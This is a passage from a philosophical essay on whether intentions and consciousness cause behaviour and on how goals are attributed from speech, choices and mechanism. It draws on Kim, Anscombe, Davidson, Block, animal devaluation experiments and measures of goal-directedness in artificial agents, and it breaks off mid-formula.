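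The coupon experiment is better evidence about content, because people who planned how to collect the coupon were more likely to collect it than people who planned how to spend it. But the plans must also have differed in the brain activity that realised them, and perhaps that activity alone caused the difference in behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives the example of a heavy green pear that tips a scale because of its weight, while its colour contributes nothing. The content of an intention might likewise contribute nothing to behaviour.

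Neither kind of experiment tests whether being conscious adds to an intention's causal power. Both groups in the coupon experiment were conscious of their plans. Libet and the researchers who followed him estimated when awareness begins, but they did not prevent awareness to see whether people would still move.

### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if an intention is something distinct from brain activity, it has nothing left to do. His argument has four premises:

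1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Mental causes are distinct from physical causes.
3. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes the event at the same time, unless two independent causes happen to coincide.
4. Actions do not regularly have two independent causes.

Suppose the woman's hand closes on the strap of her bag. By premise 1, some physical state of her brain and muscles was enough to close it. By premise 2, her intention was distinct from that state. Her intention could still have been a second, independent cause, as when lightning strikes a barn just as somebody drops a match in it. But her intention depends on her brain, so the two are not independent. It would also be an extraordinary coincidence if billions of people had two independent causes for nearly everything they did. So her intention did not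 cause her hand to close.

Premise 3 is tempting because people often reason this way. Stephen Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* takes an example from a Ray Bradbury novel, in which a boy gives orders to his town at dawn. When the courthouse clock booms, he thinks it is obeying him. The turning cogs already guarantee that the clock will boom, so his orders contribute nothing. But the boy's nerves and muscles equally guarantee that his finger will point at the eastern sky. If the same reasoning applies to his finger, his decision to point contributes nothing either.

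Kim believed that intentions have effects. *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023) explains that he accepted mental causes but rejected premise 2, the view that they are irreducible to physical ones. If her intention is the brain activity, there is only one cause, and nothing competes with it.

The usual objection is that different brain activity can realise the same mental state. A shark and a human can both be hungry for fish, though their neural activity differs. Donald Davidson avoided this objection by identifying each particular mental event with a physical event, without claiming that mental descriptions reduce to physical ones. His critics used examples like the pear to reply that even if her intention is a brain event, it might move her hand because of its physical properties and not because of what it is an intention to do.

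Dualists who think an immaterial mind acts on the body deny premise 1. The case for the premise depends mostly on physics, where it is strong. Descartes thought the mind could change the direction in which matter moves without changing its speed, but Leibniz showed that momentum, which includes direction, is conserved too. Supporters of premise 1 also cite the success of neuroscience in finding brain processes behind behaviour. The experiments on voluntary movement add little to this, because predictions like those of Soon and colleagues are far too inaccurate to identify a sufficient cause.

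Few people reject premise 4. List and Menzies (2017) point out in *My brain made me do it* that anyone who rejects it has to say that intentions don't depend on the brain, since otherwise the two causes would not be independent.

Epiphenomenalists accept the conclusion and hold that conscious states are effects of brain processes and cause nothing themselves. Thomas Huxley, whom Yablo quotes, wrote in the nineteenth century that "the feeling we call volition is not the cause of a voluntary act". He thought the feeling was only a symbol of the brain state that causes the act.

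Most philosophers who think the mind is irreducible but depends on the brain deny premise 3. List and Stoljar (2017) argue in *Does the exclusion argument put any pressure on dualism?* that dualists can plausibly deny it too, on one understanding of what it means for two properties to be distinct.

### The pigeon that pecks at red

*Determining the mental to physical relationship* describes a version of Yablo's argument against premise 3 in which a pigeon, Sophie, has learned to peck at red things and pecks at a patch that happens to be scarlet. The scarlet colour was enough to make her peck, so premise 3 implies that the redness did nothing. This seems wrong, because she would have pecked at any shade of red. Yablo concludes that causes should be proportional to their effects, meaning that they should be enough for the effect without including detail it didn't need.

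In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies turn this into a test with two conditions. A property causes an effect if, in all relevantly similar situations, the effect would occur with the property and would not occur without it. The table applies the test to Sophie.

| Possible cause | Would she peck if the patch had this property? | Would she refrain if it did not? |
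|---|---|---|
| The patch is coloured | Not always, because it might be blue | Yes |
| The patch is red | Yes | Yes |
| The patch is scarlet | Yes | Not always, because it might be crimson |

Only redness passes this test. Being scarlet is sufficient for the peck but is not its cause in this sense. If Sophie had learned to peck only at scarlet, being scarlet would be the cause instead of redness. So List and Menzies conclude that whether a cause at one level excludes a cause at another depends on the system and cannot be settled by logic alone.

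An exact pattern of neural firing, N, realised the woman's intention as she reached for her bag. N was enough to move her hand. But if one neuron had fired a millisecond later, she would presumably still have intended to go and still have picked up the bag, so N does not meet the second condition. If she had not intended to go, she would not have picked it up. Her intention, rather than N, therefore caused her to pick up the bag.

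The test also shows which intention mattered. If she had meant to arrive at quarter past seven, she would still have gone to the gym. So her going depended on her intention to go that morning, not on her intention to arrive at exactly seven.

The answer may change if we ask about a different effect. Bonicalzi and Haggard (2019), in *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, mention motor equivalence, the principle that the brain can reach the same goal through many different movements. Her intention explains why the bag ends up on her shoulder, but the exact path of her hand may well depend on details of N.

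List and Menzies also discuss a real experiment, in which Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys' brains and predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. The predictions were 67.5 per cent accurate, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. They were based on average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing produce the same average. So a monkey's intention to reach for a particular target can probably stay the same when the detailed firing changes, just as an object can stay red when its shade changes.

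The weakness of this example is that an average firing rate is itself a neural property. If it changes whenever the monkey's intention changes, it passes the test as well as the intention does. The pigeon example shows that an overly detailed description of the brain can miss the cause, but not that every description of the brain will. A reductive physicalist could say that the intention is identical to the coarser neural state.

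Other philosophers have criticised the comparison with colours. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) argues that mental states are not related to physical states as red is to scarlet, partly because a patch can't be two shades at once, whereas one realiser of a mental state doesn't rule out another. List and Menzies avoid this objection because their two conditions don't require mental and physical states to be related as red and scarlet are. But Jäger raises two objections to their account in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, and uses Yablo's work to build an alternative, which casts doubt on their rejection of premise 3.

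The two conditions are also too strict for most distal intentions. About half of the people who intend to exercise don't do it, so the woman would not go in every similar situation in which she intended to. List and Menzies leave probabilities aside for simplicity. James Woodward's interventionist account requires only that a cause change the probability of its effect, and experiments that strengthen people's intentions suggest that intentions do change the probability of behaviour.

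Kim's more basic objection was that showing that an effect depends on something does not show that the thing causes it. By "cause" he meant "produce", as when one billiard ball pushes another. List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained production clearly, and that being sufficient for an outcome is not the same as causing it. A man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not becoming pregnant, but it makes no difference, because he wouldn't have become pregnant anyway. Kim could still insist that only brain activity produces movement. But if changing people's intentions changes what they do, intentions matter for predicting and influencing behaviour, whichever meaning of "cause" is used.

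### Content that depends on the outside world

Content faces a separate problem, because what a thought is about can depend on things outside the head. Yablo discusses a person who wants water and his double on another planet, who is exactly like him inside but lives among a different liquid that looks the same, and so wants that liquid instead. Both reach out a hand in the same way, so it can seem that whatever they share inside moves the hand, and that the content of their desires plays no part in causing the movement.

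Yablo replies that this argument demands too much of causes. By its standard, something isn't a cause if some other state would have been enough without it, and hardly anything would pass that test. He also borrows W. V. Quine's example of a cat that jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there. Many different bodily states could amount to wanting to get onto that roof, and they are alike in being directed at the roof, though they may have nothing in common that an anatomist could describe. Similarly, the woman might think of her gym as the place by the station or the place where her colleague trains, and set off in either case. The content of her intention identifies what these cases have in common.

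### Changing an intention without holding the brain fixed

Interventionism seems well suited to answering Kim, because it turns a metaphysical question into one about what would happen if somebody changed the intention. But Baumgartner argues in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* that, on Woodward's original definition, intentions don't cause behaviour. An intervention on the woman's intention must not change any other cause of her behaviour that works by a separate route. By premise 1, the brain activity her intention depends on is such a cause, and nobody can change the intention without changing that activity. So no intervention on her intention is possible, and by the definition the intention causes nothing.

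*Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward, 2011) argues that a property can have effects even though it depends on the properties that realise it and is not identical with them. On this view, researchers testing whether an intention has effects should not hold fixed the brain activity that realises it. Changing that activity is part of changing the intention, so it does not confound the experiment.

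Suppose a gym instructor shuts the door whenever her class is full. Nobody can change whether the class is full while keeping the same people in it. Yet a full class can clearly cause her to shut the door, and sending one person home is an unconfounded way to test this. Woodward's answer therefore seems right for properties that are related to their realisers in the way that a class's being full is related to the people in it.

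Baumgartner points out that the revised definition only allows for mental causation, while philosophers who appeal to interventionism usually want experiments to show that it happens. This limitation is real because, if every change in an intention comes with a change in the brain, someone who thinks the brain alone causes behaviour will expect the same experimental results as someone who thinks the intention contributes.

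The limitation is more serious for consciousness than for content. Woodward's exception applies if conscious awareness depends on brain activity as the full class depends on its members. But Huxley thought brain activity causes consciousness, as a fall in air pressure causes a low barometer reading. On that view, the brain activity is an ordinary common cause of the awareness and the movement, and an experimenter would have to hold it fixed. So people have to take a position on how consciousness relates to the brain before they can agree on a fair test.

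### An experiment that would isolate consciousness

We can still ask whether people behave differently when they are aware of an intention. Imagine two groups of people who all intend to go to the gym on Monday at seven. Their intentions are equally strong and they know the same things about the gym, but only one group is aware of having the intention. An experimenter counts how many people from each group arrive. If half of one group went, she would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points.

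Giving people unconscious intentions would be harder than finding enough participants, because experimenters normally give people intentions by persuading or instructing them, and people are conscious of what they read and hear. Words flashed too briefly to notice may make someone squeeze a handgrip harder, but they probably couldn't give anyone a plan to do something at seven on Monday.

The experimenter would also have to check that both groups had the same intention. Asking people might make them aware of the intention or lead them to form one. She could try to read it from brain activity instead, but researchers would have to develop that method with people who could say what they intended, and it might not detect an intention that a person was unaware of.

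An experimenter must also decide what to keep equal between the groups. A woman who knows that she intends to go can rehearse the plan, put it in her diary and tell her sister. Preventing all this may remove what makes awareness useful. It makes more sense to match the groups when the intention forms and then let awareness have its effects.

*The biological function of consciousness* (Earl, 2014) describes an experiment in which Hansen and Skavensky used a hammer to hit briefly flashed points of light. When a light appeared during a rapid eye movement, they were not aware of seeing it, but they hit it as fast and as accurately as the lights they had seen. In other experiments, people corrected a reach within 100 to 120 milliseconds of the target moving, although becoming aware of such a movement usually takes 150 to 300 milliseconds.

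Earl infers that people control such actions unconsciously. The experiments do show that a person can aim at something without being aware of where it is. But Hansen and Skavensky were aware that they intended to hit the lights.

Earl also cites evidence that awareness matters. People with blindsight can respond to some things in a part of their visual field where they report seeing nothing, but they do not do so spontaneously. This suggests that awareness helps people act on their own initiative, although the brain damage that causes blindsight may have removed other abilities too. Earl adds that people can act against a habit only while they have the intended action in mind. A woman who means to stop for milk on her way home from the gym may walk past the shop while thinking about work. She still has the intention in some sense, since she remembers it when she opens the fridge. But the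 intention may also have weakened when it slipped her mind, so this example does not isolate the effect of awareness either.

If cold control theory is right, hypnosis comes closer, because people who respond to a suggestion intend the movement without being aware of intending it. But they have heard the suggestion, so they know which movement they are meant to make. In Pacherie's terms, they are conscious of the goal but not of the intention as their own.

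Suppose an experimenter overcame these problems and the two groups went to the gym equally often. Awareness would then be unnecessary for that action, but it might still matter for others. To test this, the experimenter could cancel the usual bus for half of each group. If the aware group went more often than the other group only when the bus was cancelled, awareness would seem to help people adapt a plan to new circumstances.

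If the aware group went more often in general, then awareness, or the brain process that comes with it, made a difference. The aware group might instead go less often, since a woman who notices her intention can reconsider. That would also be an effect of awareness, although people usually look for one that helps carry out intentions.

### What each side can accept

An epiphenomenalist can accept any of these results by saying that the groups differed in their brain activity, and that this activity produced both the awareness and the behaviour. To refute her, an experimenter would need two people with exactly the same brain activity, only one of whom had a conscious experience. Most physicalists think this is impossible, and many epiphenomenalists think that the laws of nature prevent it. Comparing the groups could show what awareness does in the sense of making an intention available for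 planning and speech, but not whether the experience itself contributes anything.

One difficulty for epiphenomenalism is that if the experience of intending has no effects, it does not cause anyone to report it, so what Libet's students experienced did not cause their reports of where the spot was on the clock. An epiphenomenalist can answer that the same brain process causes both the experience and the report, which would let the report be accurate anyway. This answer is coherent, but it removes one common motive for the view, because W then gives no evidence that conscious experience has no effects. The epiphenomenalist has to rely on an argument like Kim's instead.

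Evolution gives some reason to doubt her. Earl argues that consciousness can be an adaptation only if it changes behaviour, since it gives an animal no physical advantage such as better camouflage or stronger legs. But consciousness may not be an adaptation. It could be a by-product, like the redness of blood, which comes from the molecule that carries oxygen but does nothing for the circulation. It would be odd, though, for pain and pleasure to match harm and benefit as well as they do if they had no influence on what animals avoid and seek.

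If being aware of an intention is a brain process, as physicalists hold, that process may help guide the woman to the gym, or it may be a by-product with no effect on whether she goes. Physicalism removes one general reason for thinking that consciousness cannot have effects, but only experiments can show what a particular kind of awareness does.

Others give consciousness an integrating role. Earl mentions Bernard Baars's theory that consciousness works as a shared workspace for unconscious processes, and Francis Crick and Christof Koch's proposal that it provides a single representation to the parts of the brain that choose between plans. Earl himself thinks consciousness is the information that a "flexible response mechanism" uses when automatic responses are inadequate. All of them can accept that unconscious activity precedes a conscious urge, and that people never experience the processing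 behind a decision.

Earl concludes that consciousness has no "executive" role, but on an interventionist account it could still affect behaviour. A railway timetable doesn't choose anyone's train, but changing it changes which trains people catch. Similarly, if the mechanism that produces behaviour uses conscious information, changing that information should change what the person does.

The integrating view would be hard to defend if people who were aware of their intentions coped no better when the bus was cancelled than people who were not. Epiphenomenalists and physicalists could both accept that result without revising their views.

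## Three bases for attributing a goal: avowals, behaviour and mechanism

A man has smoked twenty cigarettes a day for years. Every January he tells his wife that he is going to quit, and he means it. He keeps nicotine patches in the bathroom and has a bet with his brother that he will quit. But he still lights a cigarette with his coffee every morning, and when he runs out he walks to the shop for more, even in the rain.

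If his wife goes by what he says, his goal is to quit. His behaviour suggests that his goal is to smoke, although the patches and the bet suggest that it is to quit. If she could see what produces his behaviour, she might find that he reaches for the packet because he expects relief, or that the smell of coffee sets off the movement out of habit, without any thought of what smoking will bring. If it is habit, lighting the morning cigarette would have no goal, even if walking to the shop has one.

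### Knowing what one is doing

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) argued that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. A smoker, for example, need not see the flame to know that he is lighting a cigarette. She defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. The question does not apply if the person answers that he didn't know he was doing it, but it does apply if he answers "For no particular reason", so an intentional action need not have a further goal.

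Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, explains Anscombe's best-known example. A man goes shopping with a list, while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If either list does not match the basket, the detective corrects his list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket. The statement "I'm going to quit" is like the shopper's list. When the man who said it on New Year's Day smokes on 2 January, the mistake is in what he does, and he may still have been sincere when he said it.

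But a shopper who sees the mismatch every week and never changes anything isn't really using the paper as a shopping list. If the smoker had never bought patches or gone an hour longer than usual without a cigarette, his wife could reasonably wonder whether he intends to quit or only wishes he could.

Anscombe's claim about knowledge is probably too strong. Donald Davidson's counterexample is a man who writes a will to provide for his children. He may doubt that it will work, but if it does, he has provided for them intentionally. *Understanding “Practical Knowledge”*, which is sympathetic to Anscombe, also concludes that people do not always know without observation what they are intentionally doing. *How We Know What We're Doing* proposes that people infer what they are doing from what they intend. This would explain why the smoker usually doesn't need to look, and why he can be wrong if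 his lighter is empty.

### One reason out of several

At eleven the smoker goes out to the fire escape at work. He wants a cigarette, and he also wants to talk to a colleague there. Davidson, in a 1963 paper, defined a "primary reason" as a favourable attitude to some kind of action combined with a belief that a particular action is of that kind. The smoker has two primary reasons, but suppose he goes out only for the cigarette. Talking to his colleague would have been just as good a reason, so what makes the cigarette the reason he acted on?

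According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson answered that the man's desire for the cigarette, not his desire to talk, caused him to go. At the time, many philosophers thought reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus.

Anscombe held that a motive is not a cause. Other philosophers who reject the causal view treat acting "in order to" do something as a basic relation that needs no causal explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these philosophers then struggle to explain why someone who goes out in order to smoke must want to smoke and believe that going out will let him. Davidson's account explains this by holding that the desire and the belief caused him to go out, which is a good reason to prefer it.

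People's mistakes about their reasons affect the two views differently. Anscombe can accept that the order of the stockings influenced which of the identical pairs shoppers chose, because she distinguishes a person's reasons from the causes of what they do. She can also say that the facilitators who typed for other people were not choosing the keys intentionally, since they did not know they were choosing them. Choice blindness is harder for her, because participants sincerely gave reasons for choices they had not made. However, she did not think that only the agent can tell what he intends, and pointed out that a description of what someone is doing often also describes what he intends.

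Such mistakes are unsurprising on Davidson's view. He treats the question of which desire sent the man to the fire escape as a question about causes, and the man may prefer one answer to the other. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) lists the traditional objection that causal theories conflict with people's privileged access to their own reasons. The experiments weaken this objection by showing that the access is less privileged than it seems. If Davidson is right, the smoker's explanation is only evidence about his reason.

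### Reading goals from choices

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, which is called revealed preference. By this approach, the man prefers smoking, because every morning he smokes a cigarette when he could leave it unlit and keep his money. The inference assumes that he chooses rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept this as a reasonable approximation in many cases, but point out that someone who fails to achieve a goal he could have achieved did not necessarily want to fail. The man may want to quit and be failing to do so.

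The inference also requires knowing what he believes. Bennett (1991) writes in *How to read minds in behavior* that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, repeats an old example in which someone who wants an ice cream cone doesn't take the one in front of him because he thinks it is a tube of axle grease.

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance deals with this by attributing beliefs and desires together. To predict a system, we work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and then what a rational agent with them would do. Someone playing chess against a computer can assume that it wants to win and predict that it will take an undefended queen, without knowing anything about the program. Dennett thought that if this strategy predicts a system reliably, the system really has beliefs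 and desires, and that we do not have to find representations inside it first. Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, counts Dennett's arguments for describing animals this way among the influential ones.

The strategy suggests that the smoker has two goals, to have a cigarette now and to be a non-smoker by summer. If his wife attributes both to him, she can predict his walk to the shop as well as his bet. But the strategy depends on working out what a rational agent with both goals would do at breakfast, and that is hard to say.

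### The machine with every answer stored

Ned Block described a machine that behaves intelligently but, he argued, has "the intelligence of a toaster". In his example, a large team of programmers writes down every conversation that could be typed in an hour with one side giving sensible answers. To keep the answers consistent, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each reply, it repeats the search for conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far.

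The programmers of Block's machine wrote all its lines before the conversation began, and the machine only looks them up. If someone asks whether it would like a visit from its nephew, it may answer that it would love one, then later ask after him and complain if he sounds reluctant. Someone who takes the intentional stance will conclude that it wants to see him. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. His argument is about intelligence, but it applies to goals too, because nothing in the machine keeps track of the nephew or of whether he is coming.

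Dennett replies to examples like this that nobody could build the machine. If the person could choose from only 1,000 remarks at each of 30 turns, the programmers would need answers for 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. In practice, anything that performs well in a long, unrestricted conversation must work out its answers in some other way, so its behaviour is good evidence of intelligence.

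This protects the test but not the definition, because Block is asking what intelligence is, not how to detect it, and so needs only a machine that is possible in principle. Simple tricks also work in narrower settings. Block describes a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. Either grandmaster could predict Jones's moves by assuming that he is trying to win. But whenever Jones wins one game by this method he must lose the other, so the method can't be for winning both, as someone watching both boards would soon notice. *Behaviorism and psychologism* similarly argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows its lack of intelligence.

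### Three agents that always choose alike

More observation exposes Jones, but it does not always help. Armstrong and Mindermann wanted to know whether an AI system could learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person with two functions. The reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner, p, turns those values into a policy, π, which says what the person does in each situation:

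p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both p and R from it. Suppose the smoker can smoke or refrain at every break, and always smokes. At least three different agents would behave this way.

| Agent | Value of smoking | Value of refraining | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher value | Smokes |
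| Perverse, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower value | Smokes |
| Fixed rule, with no reward | 0 | 0 | Smokes whatever the values are | Smokes |

The rational agent wants to smoke, the perverse agent wants to refrain but always does the opposite of what it wants, and the third agent wants nothing.

Observing behaviour in new situations does not distinguish the rational agent from the perverse agent, which minimises its reward, or from the agent that follows a fixed rule. Suppose cigarettes become so expensive that smoking has a value of −0.5 for the rational agent, who now refrains. For the perverse agent, smoking has a value of 0.5, and it takes the lower-valued option, so it also refrains. The third agent's rule could be to smoke if cigarettes are cheap and otherwise refrain. The problem remains even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every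 situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, even if only by ignoring the reward.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. Adding a few symbols to a program for the rational agent turns it into a program for the perverse one, so the two are about equally simple. The fixed rule is also close to the simplest possible explanation. A realistic account of the smoker, with his cravings and his optimism every January, would probably be longer, because it has to specify which of his actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is.

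They prove the part about the simple agents for programming languages in which such changes are easy to write. They conjecture that a realistic account must be more complicated, and support this with examples of how intricate human biases are. Even without that conjecture, the equal simplicity of R and −R is a problem, because somebody who wanted to help the smoker could not tell from his behaviour whether to offer him a cigarette or hide the packet.

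A smoker's own statements do not settle what he wants. Saying "I want to quit" is also behaviour, so a perverse agent could say it while wanting to smoke. Yet people constantly judge each other's aims and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how rational they are. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone cannot supply them.

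### Whether the rat still presses

On a third view, a goal is an internal state that represents an outcome and guides the agent towards it. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a strict version of this view for animals. They argue that an animal's action should be explained by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that it results from a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action will produce it. They worry that without some such restriction, people will attribute purposes even to sunflowers that turn towards the light.

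A hungry rat may press a lever in order to get food, or only because it has learned to press when it sees the lever, after food followed in the past. The rat would press in either case, so the devaluation test distinguishes these explanations by changing how much the rat wants the food.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then made one group dislike the food it had worked for and the other group dislike the second food. They did this by injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill, so that illness followed eating (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). When the rats could press the lever again, but got no food for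 it, those that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the other group.

The lever had to produce nothing during the test, because if disgusting pellets had kept arriving, the rats could have learned from them that pressing now had unpleasant results. Without any pellets, a rat has to combine what it learned about the lever with what it learned later about the food. The second group rules out the possibility that any illness makes rats press less. In a further test, the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

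A companion test changes the other half of the explanation, the rat's belief about what the lever does. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes this procedure, in which the experimenter starts giving the animal the same food whether or not it presses. Animals then press less, so they seem to keep track of what their pressing achieves. Psychologists have also adapted the devaluation test for people. In *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, participants tilt a vending machine left or right to get one of two products, learn that one product is now worth fewer credits, and choose again without seeing what comes out.

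After long training, rats become less sensitive to devaluation. Two rats may therefore press at the same rate, one for the food and the other out of habit, until an experimenter spoils the food. A single rat can also have both kinds of response. In one experiment in *Stimulus control of habits*, devaluation affected one of the rats' responses but not another. So it can be a mistake to attribute a goal to the whole animal rather than to a particular action.

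The internal state need not resemble a sentence. De Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that learned associations between actions and their outcomes can play the role of beliefs in such explanations, in people as well as animals.

### When a test misleads

Some behaviour looks purposeful only because the animal is in its usual surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small light meant food was coming, and pecked at the light. The experimenters then made pecking cancel the food. The pigeon gradually stopped, so food followed the light again, and the pecking returned. This cycle happened twice over 40 trials. If the pigeon had been pecking in order to eat, learning that it got food by not pecking should have made it peck less. Natural selection makes an animal's behaviour suit its normal environment whether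 or not the animal has a goal, so Heyes and Dickinson think that only unusual arrangements can show whether it has one.

A failed test is harder to interpret. In experiments that Balleine and colleagues describe, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution and then became ill after a single session. They kept pressing in a later test unless they had tasted the solution again beforehand. Until they tasted it, they apparently had not learned that they no longer liked it. The illness alone had not changed what they wanted, so an experimenter who left out the tasting step would have wrongly concluded that the rats had no goal.

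Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats responded less without a second taste. To explain the conflict, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. Half received the injection immediately and half six hours later, too late to link the illness to the sugar. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first just as much. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action and had no effect on the second. The action closest to the food seems to respond at once to a change in the food's value, while an earlier action seems to change only after the animal has tasted the food again.

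The smoker could take a similar test. Suppose a drug makes cigarettes taste foul, and he finds this out at the doctor's surgery. The next morning, his wife watches whether he reaches for the packet with his coffee, before he can taste the smoke. If he reaches for it as usual, the morning cigarette is probably a habit. If he leaves it alone, he was probably smoking for the pleasure or relief. He might still reach for the packet at breakfast but stop walking to the shop in the rain for cigarettes, because only the walk depended on what he expected to get from smoking.

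Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies here. A rat could be following a fixed rule to press unless the food has made it ill. Or a perverse rat could like the food more because of the illness, and avoid it for that reason. Researchers ignore these possibilities because they assume that illness makes food less attractive, which is an assumption about what rats want. This assumption lets them use a test of behaviour to tell whether a rat is acting out of habit or for an outcome. The test alone shows only how pressing changes after illness.

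Researchers could rule out the fixed rule if they looked inside the animal and found a state that tracked the value of the food and changed the pressing when they altered that state. This would do less to settle whether the animal is rational or perverse. A machine that gives each option a number and picks the lowest could be perverse, but an engineer would say that the numbers are costs and the machine is minimising them. If a goal is whatever outcome the mechanism steers towards, the two descriptions are equivalent. They are not equivalent for the smoker, because he can hate the outcome he is steering himself towards.

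### Choosing a basis for a purpose

Perhaps the right basis depends on why somebody wants to know. The tobacconist has to decide how many packets to order, so he should go by what the man buys and ignore what he says in January. This works as long as circumstances stay the same. If the café where the man has his coffee bans smoking, the tobacconist would also need to know something about the mechanism, namely whether the man smokes for relief or because of the coffee.

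To blame a person, we need to know what he intended. Anscombe's pumper, who keeps filling a house's cistern after learning that the water is poisoned, says that he was only doing his job. A court has good reason not to take his word for it. Much as in the devaluation test, it could ask whether he would have kept pumping if he had learned that the poison was harmless. He would have if he was working for his wages, even if he also wanted the people in the house dead, but if he only wanted them dead, he would have had no reason to continue.

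The mechanism may steer the smoker towards something he would be better off without. A friend who wants to serve his interests therefore has more reason to consider what he says, particularly when he is calm and has no cigarettes nearby, and whether he acts on it when nobody is watching.

One objection is that this makes goals relative to the observer. The tobacconist says the man wants to smoke, the friend says he wants to quit, and each is right for their own purposes. But what the man is trying to do surely doesn't depend on who asks.

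Much of this disagreement disappears if each person says exactly what they mean. They may be asking three separate questions: how many packets the smoker will buy next week, whether coffee alone makes him light up, and whether he intends to be a non-smoker by summer. The answer to each is the same whoever asks, but which answer is useful depends on the purpose. A tobacconist needs to predict sales, and he will run out of stock if he relies on New Year's resolutions to quit, whatever his theory of goals.

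The objection has more force when the purpose is to serve someone's interests. The friend who says the man really wants to quit treats the smoking as a mistake and the resolutions as expressing what he wants. Another friend might think he enjoys smoking and makes the promises to please his wife. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such judgements partly reflect the person who makes them. They cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and research in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

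Evidence can still count against one friend's view. If the man puts on a patch away from home without anyone knowing, he isn't doing it to please his wife. But he also smokes when he is away from home. To decide whether the patch or the smoking should guide someone who wants to help him, his friends have to judge how much his considered aims should count against his cravings. They can't settle that from evidence about his behaviour or brain alone.

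## Measuring goals in artificial agents from behaviour and internal states

A rat can pass the devaluation test whether or not it is conscious of wanting the food. Researchers can test a computer program in a similar way, and several groups have tried to quantify how far a program pursues a goal. The simplest measures use only a record of what the program did. Others require changing the program's surroundings or examining its internal states.

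### Agent or device

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) start from Dennett's intentional stance and ask when it predicts a system better than a mechanical description does. They call a system a device if the better description lists how it responds to each input, and an agent if the better description names what it is trying to achieve. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple. A program that plays Go well is easier to describe by its goal, because "it wants to win" is short and a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers.

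Orseau and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid where a triangle moved among four coloured balloons. The device hypothesis covered every rule that picks the next move from the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it. The agent hypothesis covered four goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for mistakes. They gave the two hypotheses equal odds, then updated the odds with Bayes' rule.

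In one run, the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. Its moves had a probability of e^−11.31 under the agent hypothesis and e^−18.16 under the device hypothesis, so they were about 940 times as probable if the triangle was an agent. This raised the probability of agency from 50 to 99.9 per cent. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the evidence favoured the device hypothesis just as clearly. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and getting there at all was good evidence of a goal.

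The method gave a 92 per cent probability that a triangle moving at random for 100 steps was a device, although neither hypothesis described its movement well. The method only compares the explanations that the researchers put in. It also classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, but staying near walls was not one of the four goals, and adding that goal might have changed the result.

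### How well a goal predicts choices

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better than chance a particular goal predicts a system's choices. In their main example, a simulated mouse sees cheese on its left or right and then moves to one side. To score the goal of getting cheese, they need to know how a mouse with that goal would behave. They don't assume that it would always succeed. For each level of success, they use the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that they add no further assumptions about the mouse's mistakes. In a single choice, such a mouse picks option d with probability

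q(d) = exp(β × U(d)) / the sum of exp(β × U) over all options

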